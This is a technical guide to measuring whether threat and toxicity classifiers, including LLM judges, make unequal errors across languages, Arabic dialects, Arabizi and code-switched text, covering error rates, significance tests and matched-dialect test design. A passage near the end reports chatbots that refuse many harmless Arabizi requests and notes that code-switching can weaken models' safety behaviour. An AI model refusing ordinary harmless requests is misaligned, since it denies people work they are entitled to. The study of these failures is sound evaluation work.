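On a test set where half the messages are threats, the same system would have a precision of 99% in A and 96% in B. An operator who read only those figures would greatly underestimate the share of false alarms in the review queue. The two error rates change less than precision does between a test set and live traffic, as long as the threats and non-threats in the test resemble the real ones.

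The false positive rates differ by 3 percentage points, and their ratio is 4. It is best to report both figures, because rates of 0.01% and 0.04% also have a ratio of 4 but differ by only three false alarms in 10,000 harmless posts.

### Why fairness measures conflict

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines *equalized odds* as both groups having the same false positive and false negative rates. Equal precision means that a flagged message is equally likely to be a threat in either group. Calibration means that messages with the same score are equally likely to be threats in either group. In the stricter sense, the score must also match the actual share of threats, so that 80% of messages scored 0.8 are threats.

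A dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, made the conflict between these measures widely known. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings are connected, because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants in the data and 39% for white ones.

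The proof is short. Out of N messages, the system correctly flags N·p·(1 − FNR) threats and wrongly flags N·(1 − p)·FPR non-threats. From the definition of precision, FP / TP = (1 − precision) / precision. Putting the two counts into this equation and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

If a system has the same precision and the same false negative rate in two languages, but the prevalence of threatening speech differs between them, its false positive rates must also differ, except in extreme cases such as a system that makes no mistakes.

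In the example, suppose threats are four times as common in B as in A, at 2% of posts. The system catches 180 of the 200 threats and wrongly flags 4% of the 9,800 non-threats, which is 392 posts. Its precision in B is now 31%, the same as in A. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both languages, but a harmless post in B is still four times as likely to be flagged. If the operator cut B's false positive rate to 1% and still caught 90% of threats, precision in B would rise to 65%, and the two languages would differ in precision instead of false positive rate. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal false negative rates alone are compatible with equal precision.

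*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a similar result for calibration. Let a be the average score of the threats and b the average score of the non-threats. If the scores are calibrated in the strict sense, the average score of all messages equals the prevalence:

pa + (1 − p)b = p, so b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

If a and b are the same in both languages, the prevalence must be the same too, unless every threat scores 1 and every non-threat scores 0. So when threats are more common in one language, a calibrated system must give higher average scores to that language's non-threats, threats or both.

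Calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision either. In one language most flagged messages may score just above the threshold, and in the other most may score close to 1.

Unequal false positive rates are therefore not enough to show that a system applies a different standard to each language, and a vendor can't refute an audit that found them by showing equal precision. The comparison also has to include prevalence. In the original example, prevalence is 0.5% in both languages, so it can't explain the gap.

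### What accuracy, macro-F1 and AUC hide

Accuracy is nearly useless for rare threats, because a system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.5% of the posts in the example. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of threats caught and the share of non-threats passed. It is only 1.5 points lower in B (93%) than in A (94.5%), although B has four times as many false alarms. Similarly, in hate speech detection, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four LLM classifiers with balanced accuracy above 95% and found that they still applied different standards to abuse of different groups.

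Macro-F1 doesn't show whether a system's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. On a test set with 1,000 threats and 1,000 non-threats, a system that makes 100 false positives and 20 false negatives has a macro-F1 of 0.94, and so does one that makes 20 false positives and 100 false negatives. At these error rates, on 10,000 posts with 50 threats, the first would raise 995 false alarms and miss one threat, while the second would raise 199 and miss five. GPT-5.6 Terra and the encoders could therefore have similar macro-F1 scores on Arabic sexism while making opposite kinds of error.

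AUC (also called AUROC) measures how reliably threats score higher than non-threats. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) uses it to compare toxicity classifiers without choosing a threshold. That is reasonable for comparing how well systems rank messages, but users experience the errors made at the operator's chosen threshold. If every score in B rose by 0.2, its AUC would stay the same, but its false positive rate at a threshold of 0.7 could rise sharply. AUC can still help diagnose a gap in error rates. If two languages have the same AUC but different error rates, setting a separate threshold for each may fix much of the problem.

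Reporting one error rate without the other can also make the worst system look like the fairest. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) ran five openly available systems on written hate speech tests in 11 languages. A keyword list flagged only 4% of the harmless Arabic sentences, compared with 53% of the harmless English ones. But it missed every Arabic sentence that expressed hatred without a slur or an explicit insult.

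### One threshold in two languages

The same toxicity threshold can be stricter in one language than in another. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues ran Google's Perspective API on German tweets about Covid vaccines and on English machine translations of them. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. An operator using the same threshold for both would have moderated about four times as many tweets in German as in English. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation, so it is more likely that the API scored German too harshly, at least at the time, than that the translation software softened the tweets.

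More recent systems have a related problem. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The models had to identify what the user wanted, and they acted alone only if their confidence was at least 0.9. Even when a model understood a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. In a separate test with 150 requests, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna acted on 60% of the English requests and 44% of the Arabic ones.

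A standard calibration check would not have revealed this. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Yao and colleagues detected no difference in this measure between English and any other language for gpt-6-luna. The requests weren't threats, but a threat classifier with the same weakness would miss more threats outside English at any fixed threshold.

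The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models and recommends setting each threshold with a few hundred labelled items in that language. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that an error limit calibrated in English didn't hold in other languages, and that each language needs its own calibration sample.

A few hundred random messages would contain far too few threats. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 400 messages contain about two. A threshold meant to flag 1% of 400 non-threats would also be unreliable, because it depends on the four that score highest. The operator needs a larger sample with a higher share of threats, and should keep it separate from the messages used to test the system.

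Separate thresholds also can't make a system better at telling messages apart. When Yao and colleagues set a threshold for each language to target a 5% error rate, the share of requests the models handled was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average across the other languages. On the full set of Arabic requests, no threshold brought gpt-6-luna's error rate down to 5%.

### How many messages to test

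A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a test would detect a real gap of the stated size four times in five, and would find a gap where none exists one time in 20. The number of messages needed in each language is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Telling false positive rates of 1% and 4% apart takes about 420 non-threats per language, while telling 1% and 2% apart takes about 2,300. For false negative rates of 10% and 20%, it takes about 200 threats per language, which means collecting 40,000 random posts to find them.

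Many published test sets are too small to detect anything but large gaps. Bazaid and Zubiaga's test sets contain 430 to 465 comments per dialect, of which roughly 240 to 280 are not sexist. That is enough to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 10% to about 19%. Detecting a rise to 15% would require nearly 700 non-sexist comments per dialect.

Each rate also needs a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. For small counts and rates near zero, the Wilson interval works better than the usual "plus or minus". With e as the observed error rate, n as the number of messages and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it runs between:

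[e + z²/2n ± z√(e(1 − e)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The system in the example misses 5 of 50 threats, or 10%, with a confidence interval of 4% to 21%. Its false positive rate in A is much more certain, with an interval of 0.8% to 1.2%, because it is based on nearly 10,000 non-threats.

For the difference between two languages, the approximate 95% interval is:

(e₂ − e₁) ± 1.96√[e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁ + e₂(1 − e₂)/n₂]

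In the example, the false positive rate is 2.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher in language B. The false negative rates are equal, but the interval for their difference runs from −12 to +12 points. The system could be considerably worse at catching threats in one language than in the other, and 50 threats per language are too few to show it.

If a system makes no errors on n messages, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, since at that rate the chance of seeing no errors is about 5%. With no false positives on 300 harmless messages, for example, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, or about 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless messages. When comparing two languages, dividing by an observed error rate of zero makes the ratio infinite or undefined, so the difference between the rates is the better measure in that case.

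### Repeated authors and many dialects

These formulas assume that the messages are independent. But if one man ends ten messages to his brother with "I'll slaughter you", a system that misreads one will probably misread the rest. If a sample of n messages has m from each author, and errors on the same author's messages have a correlation of r, the sample gives about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent messages. For example, if r is 0.3, 1,000 harmless messages, ten from each of 100 authors, give only about as much information as 270 independent ones.

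*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a clustered standard error that accounts for authors contributing unequal numbers of messages by adding a term for every pair of messages from the same author. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates clustered standard errors and sample sizes. Collecting one message per author is simpler.

Comparing five dialects, for example, means testing ten pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would often produce at least one false gap by chance. Holm's correction makes the test stricter by requiring the smallest of the ten p-values to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. The researcher stops at the first p-value that fails.

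The measured gap between the best and worst dialect can exaggerate the true gap, because some dialect will come last by chance even if all have the same true error rate. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten language varieties that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 messages in each, the average gap between best and worst was 9.2 percentage points, and with 400 it was still 4.6. The usual bootstrap, which resamples the messages within each variety to get an interval, doesn't solve this. When the true gap was 10 points, the resulting 95% intervals included it only 64–76% of the time. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that exaggerated gaps may lead developers to give up more accuracy than necessary to close them.

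A permutation test is more reliable. The researcher pools the system's results, shuffles them among the dialects while keeping each dialect's number of messages the same, and records the new gap. The average gap over several thousand shuffles is the gap to expect by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. If some authors wrote more than one message, the researcher keeps each author's messages together when shuffling.

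The test changes how to read one of Sabadin and colleagues' Arabic results. PolyGuard, a moderation model for 17 languages, flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language. It flagged 61% in English, well outside Arabic's Wilson interval of 66–72%. But many of the sentences shared templates, and when the researchers ran the test by shuffling whole templates, the 12.3-point gap between the best and worst of the 11 languages was about what chance would produce (12.6 points).

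The evidence that PolyGuard protects Arabic speakers less is much stronger than the evidence that it silences them more. PolyGuard missed 16% of the Arabic sentences with implicit hate and 0.7% of the English ones. The gap between languages was 15 points, compared with 8 expected by chance. This excludes Hindi, which was written in Latin letters in the test and had an even higher miss rate. All three researchers work for or advise a company that sells moderation software, although they tested none of its products.

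### LLM answers that change between runs

An LLM judge may give different answers when it is shown the same message more than once. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran content moderation systems five times each, mostly at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.74 percentage points. That is small for accuracy but can matter for a false positive rate. It amounts to about ten answers on the study's 1,400 prompts, of which only 300 were harmless. If all ten changed answers were on harmless prompts, the false positive rate would move by more than 3 points.

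Other systems vary more. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine points. In Messing's own test, three LLMs judged whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average result, while repeated runs added less than 0.5%. In this test and a second one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small.

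Whether to test more than one LLM judge depends on the claim. An operator who has already chosen a judge wants to know that judge's error rates, so the estimate doesn't need to account for differences between judges. A researcher who writes that "LLMs" flag too many Moroccan jokes needs to test several.

Running the model three times on each of 400 messages also still gives a sample of only 400 messages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates noise in the model's answers from noise in the choice of test items. Averaging several runs reduces only the first. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, similarly separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions like them. A claim about Moroccan Arabic in general goes beyond the messages tested, so it needs the wider interval that accounts for the choice of messages.

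How a researcher combines the runs can determine whether a result counts as significant. When Bazaid and Zubiaga averaged the scores of GPT-5.6 Terra's three runs, its macro-F1 was 0.028 higher than AraBERT's, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.053. The interval included zero when they took a majority vote of the runs instead. It is best to choose the method before seeing the results.

### Equal error rates or the least total harm

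In the example, the operator could raise the threshold in B until its false positive rate fell to 1%. Suppose the system then caught only 70% of B's threats. The higher threshold would remove about 298 false alarms and add ten missed threats. It would reduce total harm if one missed threat does less harm than about 30 false alarms.

To minimise overall harm, an operator first decides how many false alarms, k, are as bad as one missed threat. The operator should then flag any message whose probability of being a threat is above 1/(k + 1), which is about 3% when k = 30. This rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they are real probabilities, in each language. Using the rule in both languages treats equally likely threats alike, but the error rates will usually differ.

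The main argument for this approach is that equalising error rates can make people worse off. An operator could also close the gap by lowering the threshold in A until its false positive rate reached 4%. That would add nearly 300 false alarms in A without helping speakers of B. Raising the threshold in B instead would equalise the false positive rates, but the system would then miss 30% of threats in B and 10% in A.

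The argument for equal error rates is that errors affect people, and a low total can hide which people they affect. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk rating brings a fixed extra penalty, the difference in average penalty between harmless members of two groups equals that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a flag brought a seven-day suspension, a harmless post would lead to an average suspension of 1.7 hours in A and 6.7 hours in B. An operator who looked only at the total would also have little reason to improve the system for a small language, since errors in that language would barely change the total.

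Minimising harm also depends on guesses about how harmful each kind of error is. In the estimates that Chouldechova quotes for crime prediction, a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false positive. Raising the threshold in B would be worthwhile if the ratio were 15, but not if it were 40. The ratio may also differ between languages, for instance if police in one country arrest people over flagged posts.

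Minimising harm is probably the better rule for setting thresholds, provided the operator counts harm separately in each language and caps both error rates. The gap is a better guide to where the system needs work. More training data and better prompts for B could reduce both kinds of error.

### The minimum table

A report on two languages should include at least the following. The figures come from the example, except those for the threshold, AUC and repeated runs, which are invented.

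| | Language A | Language B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-threats wrongly flagged | 100 of 9,950 | 398 of 9,950 | |
| False positive rate (95% interval) | 1.0% (0.8–1.2%) | 4.0% (3.6–4.4%) | +3.0 points (2.6 to 3.4); ratio 4.0 (3.2 to 5.0) |
| Threats missed | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | |
| False negative rate (95% interval) | 10% (4–21%) | 10% (4–21%) | 0 points (−12 to +12); ratio 1.0 |
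| Prevalence in live traffic | 0.5% | 0.5% | |
| Precision at that prevalence (95% interval) | 31% (24–39%) | 10% (8–13%) | −21 points |
| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.70 | |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Posts per author | 1 | 1 | |
| False positive rate over five runs | 0.9–1.1% | 3.8–4.2% | |

The precision intervals here assume a random sample of posts. If the researcher added extra threats to the test set, they have to calculate precision from the two error rates and a separate estimate of how common threats are in live traffic. For an LLM judge, the report should also give the model version and the full prompt. If it compares more than two dialects, it should include the gap between the best and worst, the gap expected by chance, and the permutation p-value.

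## Testing the same message in different dialects, scripts and language mixes

A gap in error rates between two dialects may come from differences in topic between the test sets. A matched-content test rules this out by giving the system the same message in both dialects. If the system flags "we'll slaughter you in the match tomorrow" in Moroccan Arabic but not in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the topic can't be the reason. ArabicDialectSafety labels every prompt by dialect, but it can't serve as a matched test because its prompts differ across dialects.

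### How to run the test

The researcher should take some of the original messages from each variety under test. If all the originals are in Modern Standard Arabic, every other version will be a translation, and the system may do worse on the translations simply because they read stiffly.

Native speakers then write the other versions. They need to know who is writing to whom and why, since a translator who sees only "I'll slaughter you" can't tell whether it should sound like a joke. Arabizi versions should come from people who text that way. Moroccans usually write *ch* where Egyptians write *sh*, so a program that uses one set of spelling rules will produce Arabizi that looks foreign in one of the two countries.

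Other native speakers, who haven't seen the original, check each version for meaning, force and naturalness. They explain the message in their own words, rate how serious it sounds and say whether anyone would really write it. Force is the easiest of these to lose. For example, "I shall strike you" and "I'll smack you" describe much the same act, but only the second sounds like something a relative might say.

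Some messages will fail the check however good the writer is. Friends rarely taunt each other in MSA, so an MSA version of the football boast may sound like a parody of a war bulletin. Leaving such a message out of the comparison is better than treating the two versions as equivalent.

The system then classifies every version several times, with the same prompt and settings, to measure how often its answers to identical text change. If 4% of answers change between two runs on the same text, a 5% rate of change between two dialects is mostly noise. Taking the majority answer from five runs reduces this noise.

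Finally, the researcher counts the changed answers in each direction. In an invented example, a system reads 300 harmless messages, each in both Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and Moroccan Arabic.

| | Passed in Moroccan | Flagged in Moroccan |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in MSA | 249 | 27 |
| Flagged in MSA | 6 | 18 |

The answer changed on 33 messages, or 11%. The false positive rate is 8% in MSA (24 of 300) and 15% in Moroccan (45 of 300). McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a lopsided split among the changed answers. With b and c as the counts in each direction:

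χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (27 − 6)² / 33 = 13.4

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 17 answers had changed one way and 16 the other, the system would be just as inconsistent, but its false positive rates would be almost equal. A report should therefore give both counts, not just their total.

Matching also saves work. Telling false positive rates of 10% and 15% apart takes nearly 700 harmless messages per dialect when the messages differ. In a matched test, the number is roughly:

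n = 7.85 × (u + v) / (u − v)²

Here u and v are the shares of answers that change in each direction. If 7% change one way and 2% the other, about 280 messages are enough.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

Two versions of a message that mean the same thing should get the same label, so if a system flags one and passes the other, one answer must be wrong. The test alone can't show which. For example, if a system flags "may God break your hand" in Egyptian Arabic but passes it in Modern Standard Arabic, the error is a false negative if wishes for harm count as threats and a false positive if they don't. Native speakers have to label the versions before anyone can classify the error.

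A system can also be wrong in every version. One that never flags anything would pass a matched test perfectly.

In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) measured how consistent LLMs' toxicity ratings were and how well they agreed with people's. They used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written English statements about minority groups that people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. They produced versions in 60 varieties from 10 groups of related languages and dialects, and had five LLMs rate 380 statements in each variety. The 2024 version of the paper lists nine Arabic varieties: MSA, Egyptian, Moroccan, Tunisian, northern and southern Levantine, Najdi (central Saudi Arabia), North Mesopotamian and Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemen). The results don't isolate threats, because the highest rating, 5, also covers incitement and severe hate speech.

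For each statement, Faisal and colleagues took the difference d between the rating in each of the eight dialects and the rating in MSA. They then calculated:

consistency = 1 − D/4, where D is the average over all statements of √[(d₁² + … + d₈²) / 8]

They divide by 4 because that is the largest possible difference on a five-point scale. The results for Arabic, as percentages, were:

| Model | Consistency across Arabic dialects | Similarity to human ratings | Macro-F1 |
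|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.2 | 58.2 | 17.6 |
| Mistral NeMo | 89.0 | 62.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.5 | 68.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.5 | 64.4 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 | 63.9 | 24.4 |

These consistency scores make the ratings seem more consistent than they are. A model would score 91.2 if its rating of every statement changed by one point in one of the eight dialects, and 82.3 if it changed by one point in four of them. Whether a one-point change matters depends on the operator's threshold. If the system flags ratings of 4 and above, a change from 3 to 4 affects the decision but a change from 1 to 2 does not.

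The scores for Gemma and NeMo are weak evidence because they rest on only 13 and 61 statements, respectively. For every other statement, the model failed to give a valid rating in at least one of the 60 varieties.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model in Arabic but agreed least with people. Translation can't be the main reason for this low agreement, because GPT-4.1 also agreed least with people on the English statements. Translation could still have lowered agreement in Arabic, because the people had rated the English originals. A model that correctly noticed that a translation had softened an insult would be counted as disagreeing with them.

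For English statements a model had rated as toxic, it gave the versions in other languages and dialects a lower rating about half the time. The models differed more in how often they raised their ratings of statements they had rated as harmless in English. GPT-4.1 usually did so in fewer than 10% of cases, while Qwen did so in up to 59% of cases in Sotho, a language of southern Africa. If the translations were as toxic or harmless as the originals, the models would miss more toxicity outside English, and some would also raise more false alarms.

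Only the Bengali translations were checked by people to see whether they were as toxic as the English originals. Two bilingual raters gave 100 Bengali sentences an average toxicity of 2.46 and the originals 2.51, but some sentences could have become harsher and others milder without changing the average much. For the Arabic dialects, Faisal and colleagues relied on automatic measures of translation quality. A machine-made "Moroccan" sentence may be mostly Modern Standard Arabic with a few words changed, so similar ratings for the two versions would be little evidence that a model judges Moroccan Arabic consistently.

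The problem also appears outside toxicity judgments. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested five models on five kinds of judging task in 25 languages. Agreement between languages, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers), averaged only about 0.3. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

### Adding dialect features or naming the speaker

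A model might react to the dialect itself or to what the dialect reveals about the speaker. Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, tried to separate the two, using 3,000 English posts, 600 of them hateful. In one condition, they put a phrase such as "The Indian person said" before the post. In the other, Llama 3 8B rewrote the post with features of the speaker's dialect, such as "Chalo na" for an Indian speaker. The five identities were British, Indian, Singaporean, Jamaican and African-American. The table gives the share of answers that differed from the answer to the unmarked post, from the identity with the lowest share to the one with the highest.

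| Model | Identity named | Dialect features added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.8–2.3% | 7.7–10.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.0–3.7% | 8.9–12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.5–13.3% | 20.0–23.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4–24.0% | 12.1–15.3% |

Dialect features changed more answers than naming an identity did in every model except the smallest. The final version of the paper, *Who Speaks Matters* (2025), reports the same overall pattern for three LLMs and one other language model. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

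GPT-4-turbo classified 99% of the original posts correctly, so if the rewritten posts meant the same as the originals, nearly all of its changed answers were new mistakes. But at least one of the published examples doesn't mean the same. The original reads "I wanna shoot these kid like a good American". The British version replaces the shooting with "a good ol' fashioned British bashing", and Llama 3 8B no longer called the post hateful. The Indian and Jamaican versions kept the shooting, and the model called both hateful. Its answer for the British version may still be wrong, since beating children is also harmful, but that rewrite changed the kind of violence as well as the dialect.

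Refusals are another source of false changes. In 372 of 15,000 cases, Llama 3 8B returned a refusal instead of a rewritten post. Hateful posts account for 3,000 of the rewrites, so if most of the refusals came from them, up to one in eight "hateful" versions was actually a refusal. A classifier that correctly labelled these refusals harmless would appear inconsistent. Malik and colleagues checked a random sample of the rewrites and judged the meaning intact, but for a matched test someone should read every version.

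Naming the speaker can turn a threat into a report of one, so a good threat classifier might properly give different answers for "I'll slaughter you" and "The Moroccan man said, 'I'll slaughter you'". Comparing the second sentence with "The man said, 'I'll slaughter you'" would isolate the effect of the word "Moroccan".

### Telling the model the dialect

Telling an LLM judge which dialect a message is in, for example by writing "this message is in Moroccan Arabic" in the prompt, may increase bias against that dialect, as it did in the nearest English experiment. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had LLMs such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, and trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers gave negative labels, such as "hate" or "abuse", to tweets in African-American English more often than to tweets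 in Standard American English. They also had a higher false positive rate on the African-American English tweets. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made negative labels for those tweets even more common.

Each dialect had its own set of tweets, so differences in content could explain part of the gap between the dialects. Adding the dialect to the prompt doesn't change what a tweet says, so the increase is harder to attribute to content.

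The same information could be useful in Arabic. *Ya'tik al-'afiya* is a blessing in Levantine and an insult in Moroccan, and a judge given the dialect has a better chance of choosing the right meaning. This can be tested by running each message with three prompts: one that names no dialect, one that names the right dialect and one that names a wrong dialect. If the right name reduces errors and the wrong one adds them, the model is using the name to interpret the words. If the word "Moroccan" makes the model flag a larger share of messages even when they are Egyptian, the model associates Moroccans with threats, and the operator should leave the name out.

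The language of the instructions should also be tested. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) cites a study of hate speech prompts in eight languages, including Arabic, in which different prompting strategies helped in different languages. To measure the effect on judgments of threats, a researcher can keep the messages fixed and switch the instructions from English to Arabic. Bilingual readers should compare the two sets of instructions first, because a translated definition can be wider or narrower than the original, as happened when Meta's rule on "martyr" became a rule on *shaheed*.

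### Roman Urdu and Arabizi

There is little direct evidence on how well LLMs classify Arabizi, and no matched test of threat labels in Arabizi appears to exist. Urdu is a partial comparison because its speakers write it in either a form of the Arabic script or Latin letters (Roman Urdu), and often mix it with English.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues had five LLMs label about 4,400 posts from five datasets as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts into English and labelled its own translations. In the study, a post counts as "missed in Urdu" if the model labelled the original normal but the translation hateful or offensive. The last column below shows all other label changes, calculated by subtraction.

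| Model | Label changed | Missed in Urdu | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% | 21.7% |

The "missed in Urdu" figures depend on the model's English labels being right, and they leave out most of the label changes between the two languages. Some of the other changes are between "hateful" and "offensive", which may not matter much to an operator who removes both. Others are posts that a model labelled harmful in Urdu but normal in English, which may be false positives in Urdu. A model that flagged every Urdu post would have a miss rate of zero, so GPT-4o may have the lowest miss rate in the table because it labels Urdu more harshly in general.

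The combined figures understate how often labels changed on posts in Urdu script, because about two-fifths of the posts were in Latin letters and the labels on those changed least. The study also had no useful measure of noise, meaning how many labels would have changed if the models had labeled the same Urdu posts twice. Its control was a set of English posts that needed no translation, so their rate of change was zero by construction.

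A consistency test can miss errors that models repeat across languages. In this study, all five models answered "normal" in the original language on 1,216 posts that the datasets' annotators had labelled "hateful". If the models also answered "normal" on the translations, these posts count as consistent. Nobody has reviewed them yet, so the models, the annotators or some of each may be wrong. One of the datasets had a separate label for threats, but Kara-Isitt and colleagues merged it into "hateful", so there is no result for threats alone.

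The share of labels that changed depended heavily on the translator. On a subset of 125 posts, the three strongest models changed 10–14% of their labels with their own translations, 12–15% with Google's, and 19–25% with those from NLLB-200, a free translation model from Meta. Kara-Isitt and colleagues think NLLB's translations were probably worse. Faisal and colleagues also began with NLLB for their Arabic dialects, but had GPT-4 correct its output.

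The Roman posts were different posts, drawn from different datasets, so the lower rate of change for Roman Urdu and for mixed Urdu and English may not be due to the script. Latin letters might help, perhaps because text written in them has more in common with the English text that models mostly learn from, but a researcher would have to write the same posts in both scripts to test this.

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) converted the same Arabic prompts into several forms to test whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, not whether they recognise threats. They gave five models 730 prompts in MSA, Egyptian, Levantine, Arabizi and deliberately noisy Arabic. The models did worst on Arabizi.

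| Model | Harmful Arabizi prompts refused | Harmless Arabizi prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 8% |
| Fanar 9B | 44% | 3% |
| ALLaM 7B | 70% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 50% |

Qwen and Fanar refused far fewer harmful requests in Arabizi than in MSA, while ALLaM and Llama kept refusing most harmful requests but also refused about half of the harmless ones. Fanar and ALLaM both specialise in Arabic, so specialising didn't prevent either failure. A threat classifier that couldn't read Arabizi might pass nearly everything or flag nearly everything, and an operator can't predict which without testing it.

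To check their conversions, Zbib and colleagues had two people read 30 prompts in each form. The readers judged 27 of the Egyptian and 27 of the Levantine versions natural or mostly natural, but only 22 of the Arabizi ones. Another six Arabizi versions were understandable but unnatural, and two were invalid or had changed meaning. Those two are 7% of the Arabizi versions, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 21%. Bad conversions alone could therefore account for a difference of several percentage points in a matched test.

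Another AI model, Qwen3Guard, classified each response as a refusal or not. It matched human labels 78% of the time for Arabizi and 88–95% of the time for the other four forms. Anyone who uses one model to grade another should measure the grader's errors separately for each form, as with human annotators.

### Where the languages switch

In mixed text, a model's judgment may depend on which words are in which language. In the earlier example, *demain ndb7ek f le match*, the violent verb is Arabic and the words that make it a joke are French. A researcher can separate the possible causes by writing four versions of each message.

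| Violent verb | Mention of the match | If only this version gets a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | The model takes the Arabic boast literally |
| Arabic | French | The model reads the verb but doesn't use the French context |
| French | Arabic | The model reads the verb but doesn't use the Arabic context |
| French | French | The model takes the French boast literally |

If the model flags both mixed versions but neither single-language version, the difficulty is probably the switch between languages, and better training in either language alone may not fix it. The test also needs real threats, because a model that ignored every violent verb would still judge all four boasts correctly.

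Native speakers matter here too, because they know how a phrase sounds and how people mix languages. In French, *massacrer* works as a football boast, but *égorger*, the literal translation of "slaughter", sounds like a crime. Moroccans don't switch languages at random, so a sentence that changes language after every word would test something nobody writes.

Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, report that mixing English with Roman Urdu can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and that models with instruction tuning or reasoning abilities are less affected. This study also concerns how models respond to requests, so while it is a reason to test threats that mix languages, it doesn't provide an error rate for judging them.

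### A small functional test for threats

Matched versions are most informative when each message tests one ability and has an agreed label. Multilingual HateCheck applies this idea to hate speech in ten languages, including Arabic. It groups its sentences by type, such as direct threats against a group or posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, so developers can see which types a model gets wrong. But the test set covers only attacks on protected groups, and it has a single Arabic set instead of one for each dialect.

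A similar set for threats could start with six types. The examples here are in English, and the labels follow the definition of a threat as a statement of intended harm.

| Type | Example | Threat? | What an error would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal threat | "Come near my sister again and I'll slaughter you." | Yes | The system misses plain threats in this variety |
| Idiom | "The prices have slaughtered us." | No | It takes the verb literally |
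| Quotation | "He wrote 'I'll slaughter you' last night. Should I call the police?" | No | It confuses the victim with the sender |
| Counter-speech | "Never write 'I'll slaughter you' to a referee." | No | It ignores what the writer says about the threat |
| Curse | "May God break your hand." | No | It treats a wish as an intention |
| Sports talk | "We'll slaughter you in the match tomorrow." | No | It ignores the match |

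Five of the six examples use the verb "slaughter", so a system that looked only for that word would flag all five and be right about one. An operator worried about veiled threats should add them as another type.

Idioms need the most adaptation. If Egyptians don't say that prices slaughter them, the Egyptian version should use the violent expression they do use for high prices. This makes the comparison less exact, but a literal translation would test whether the system understands an expression that Egyptians don't use.

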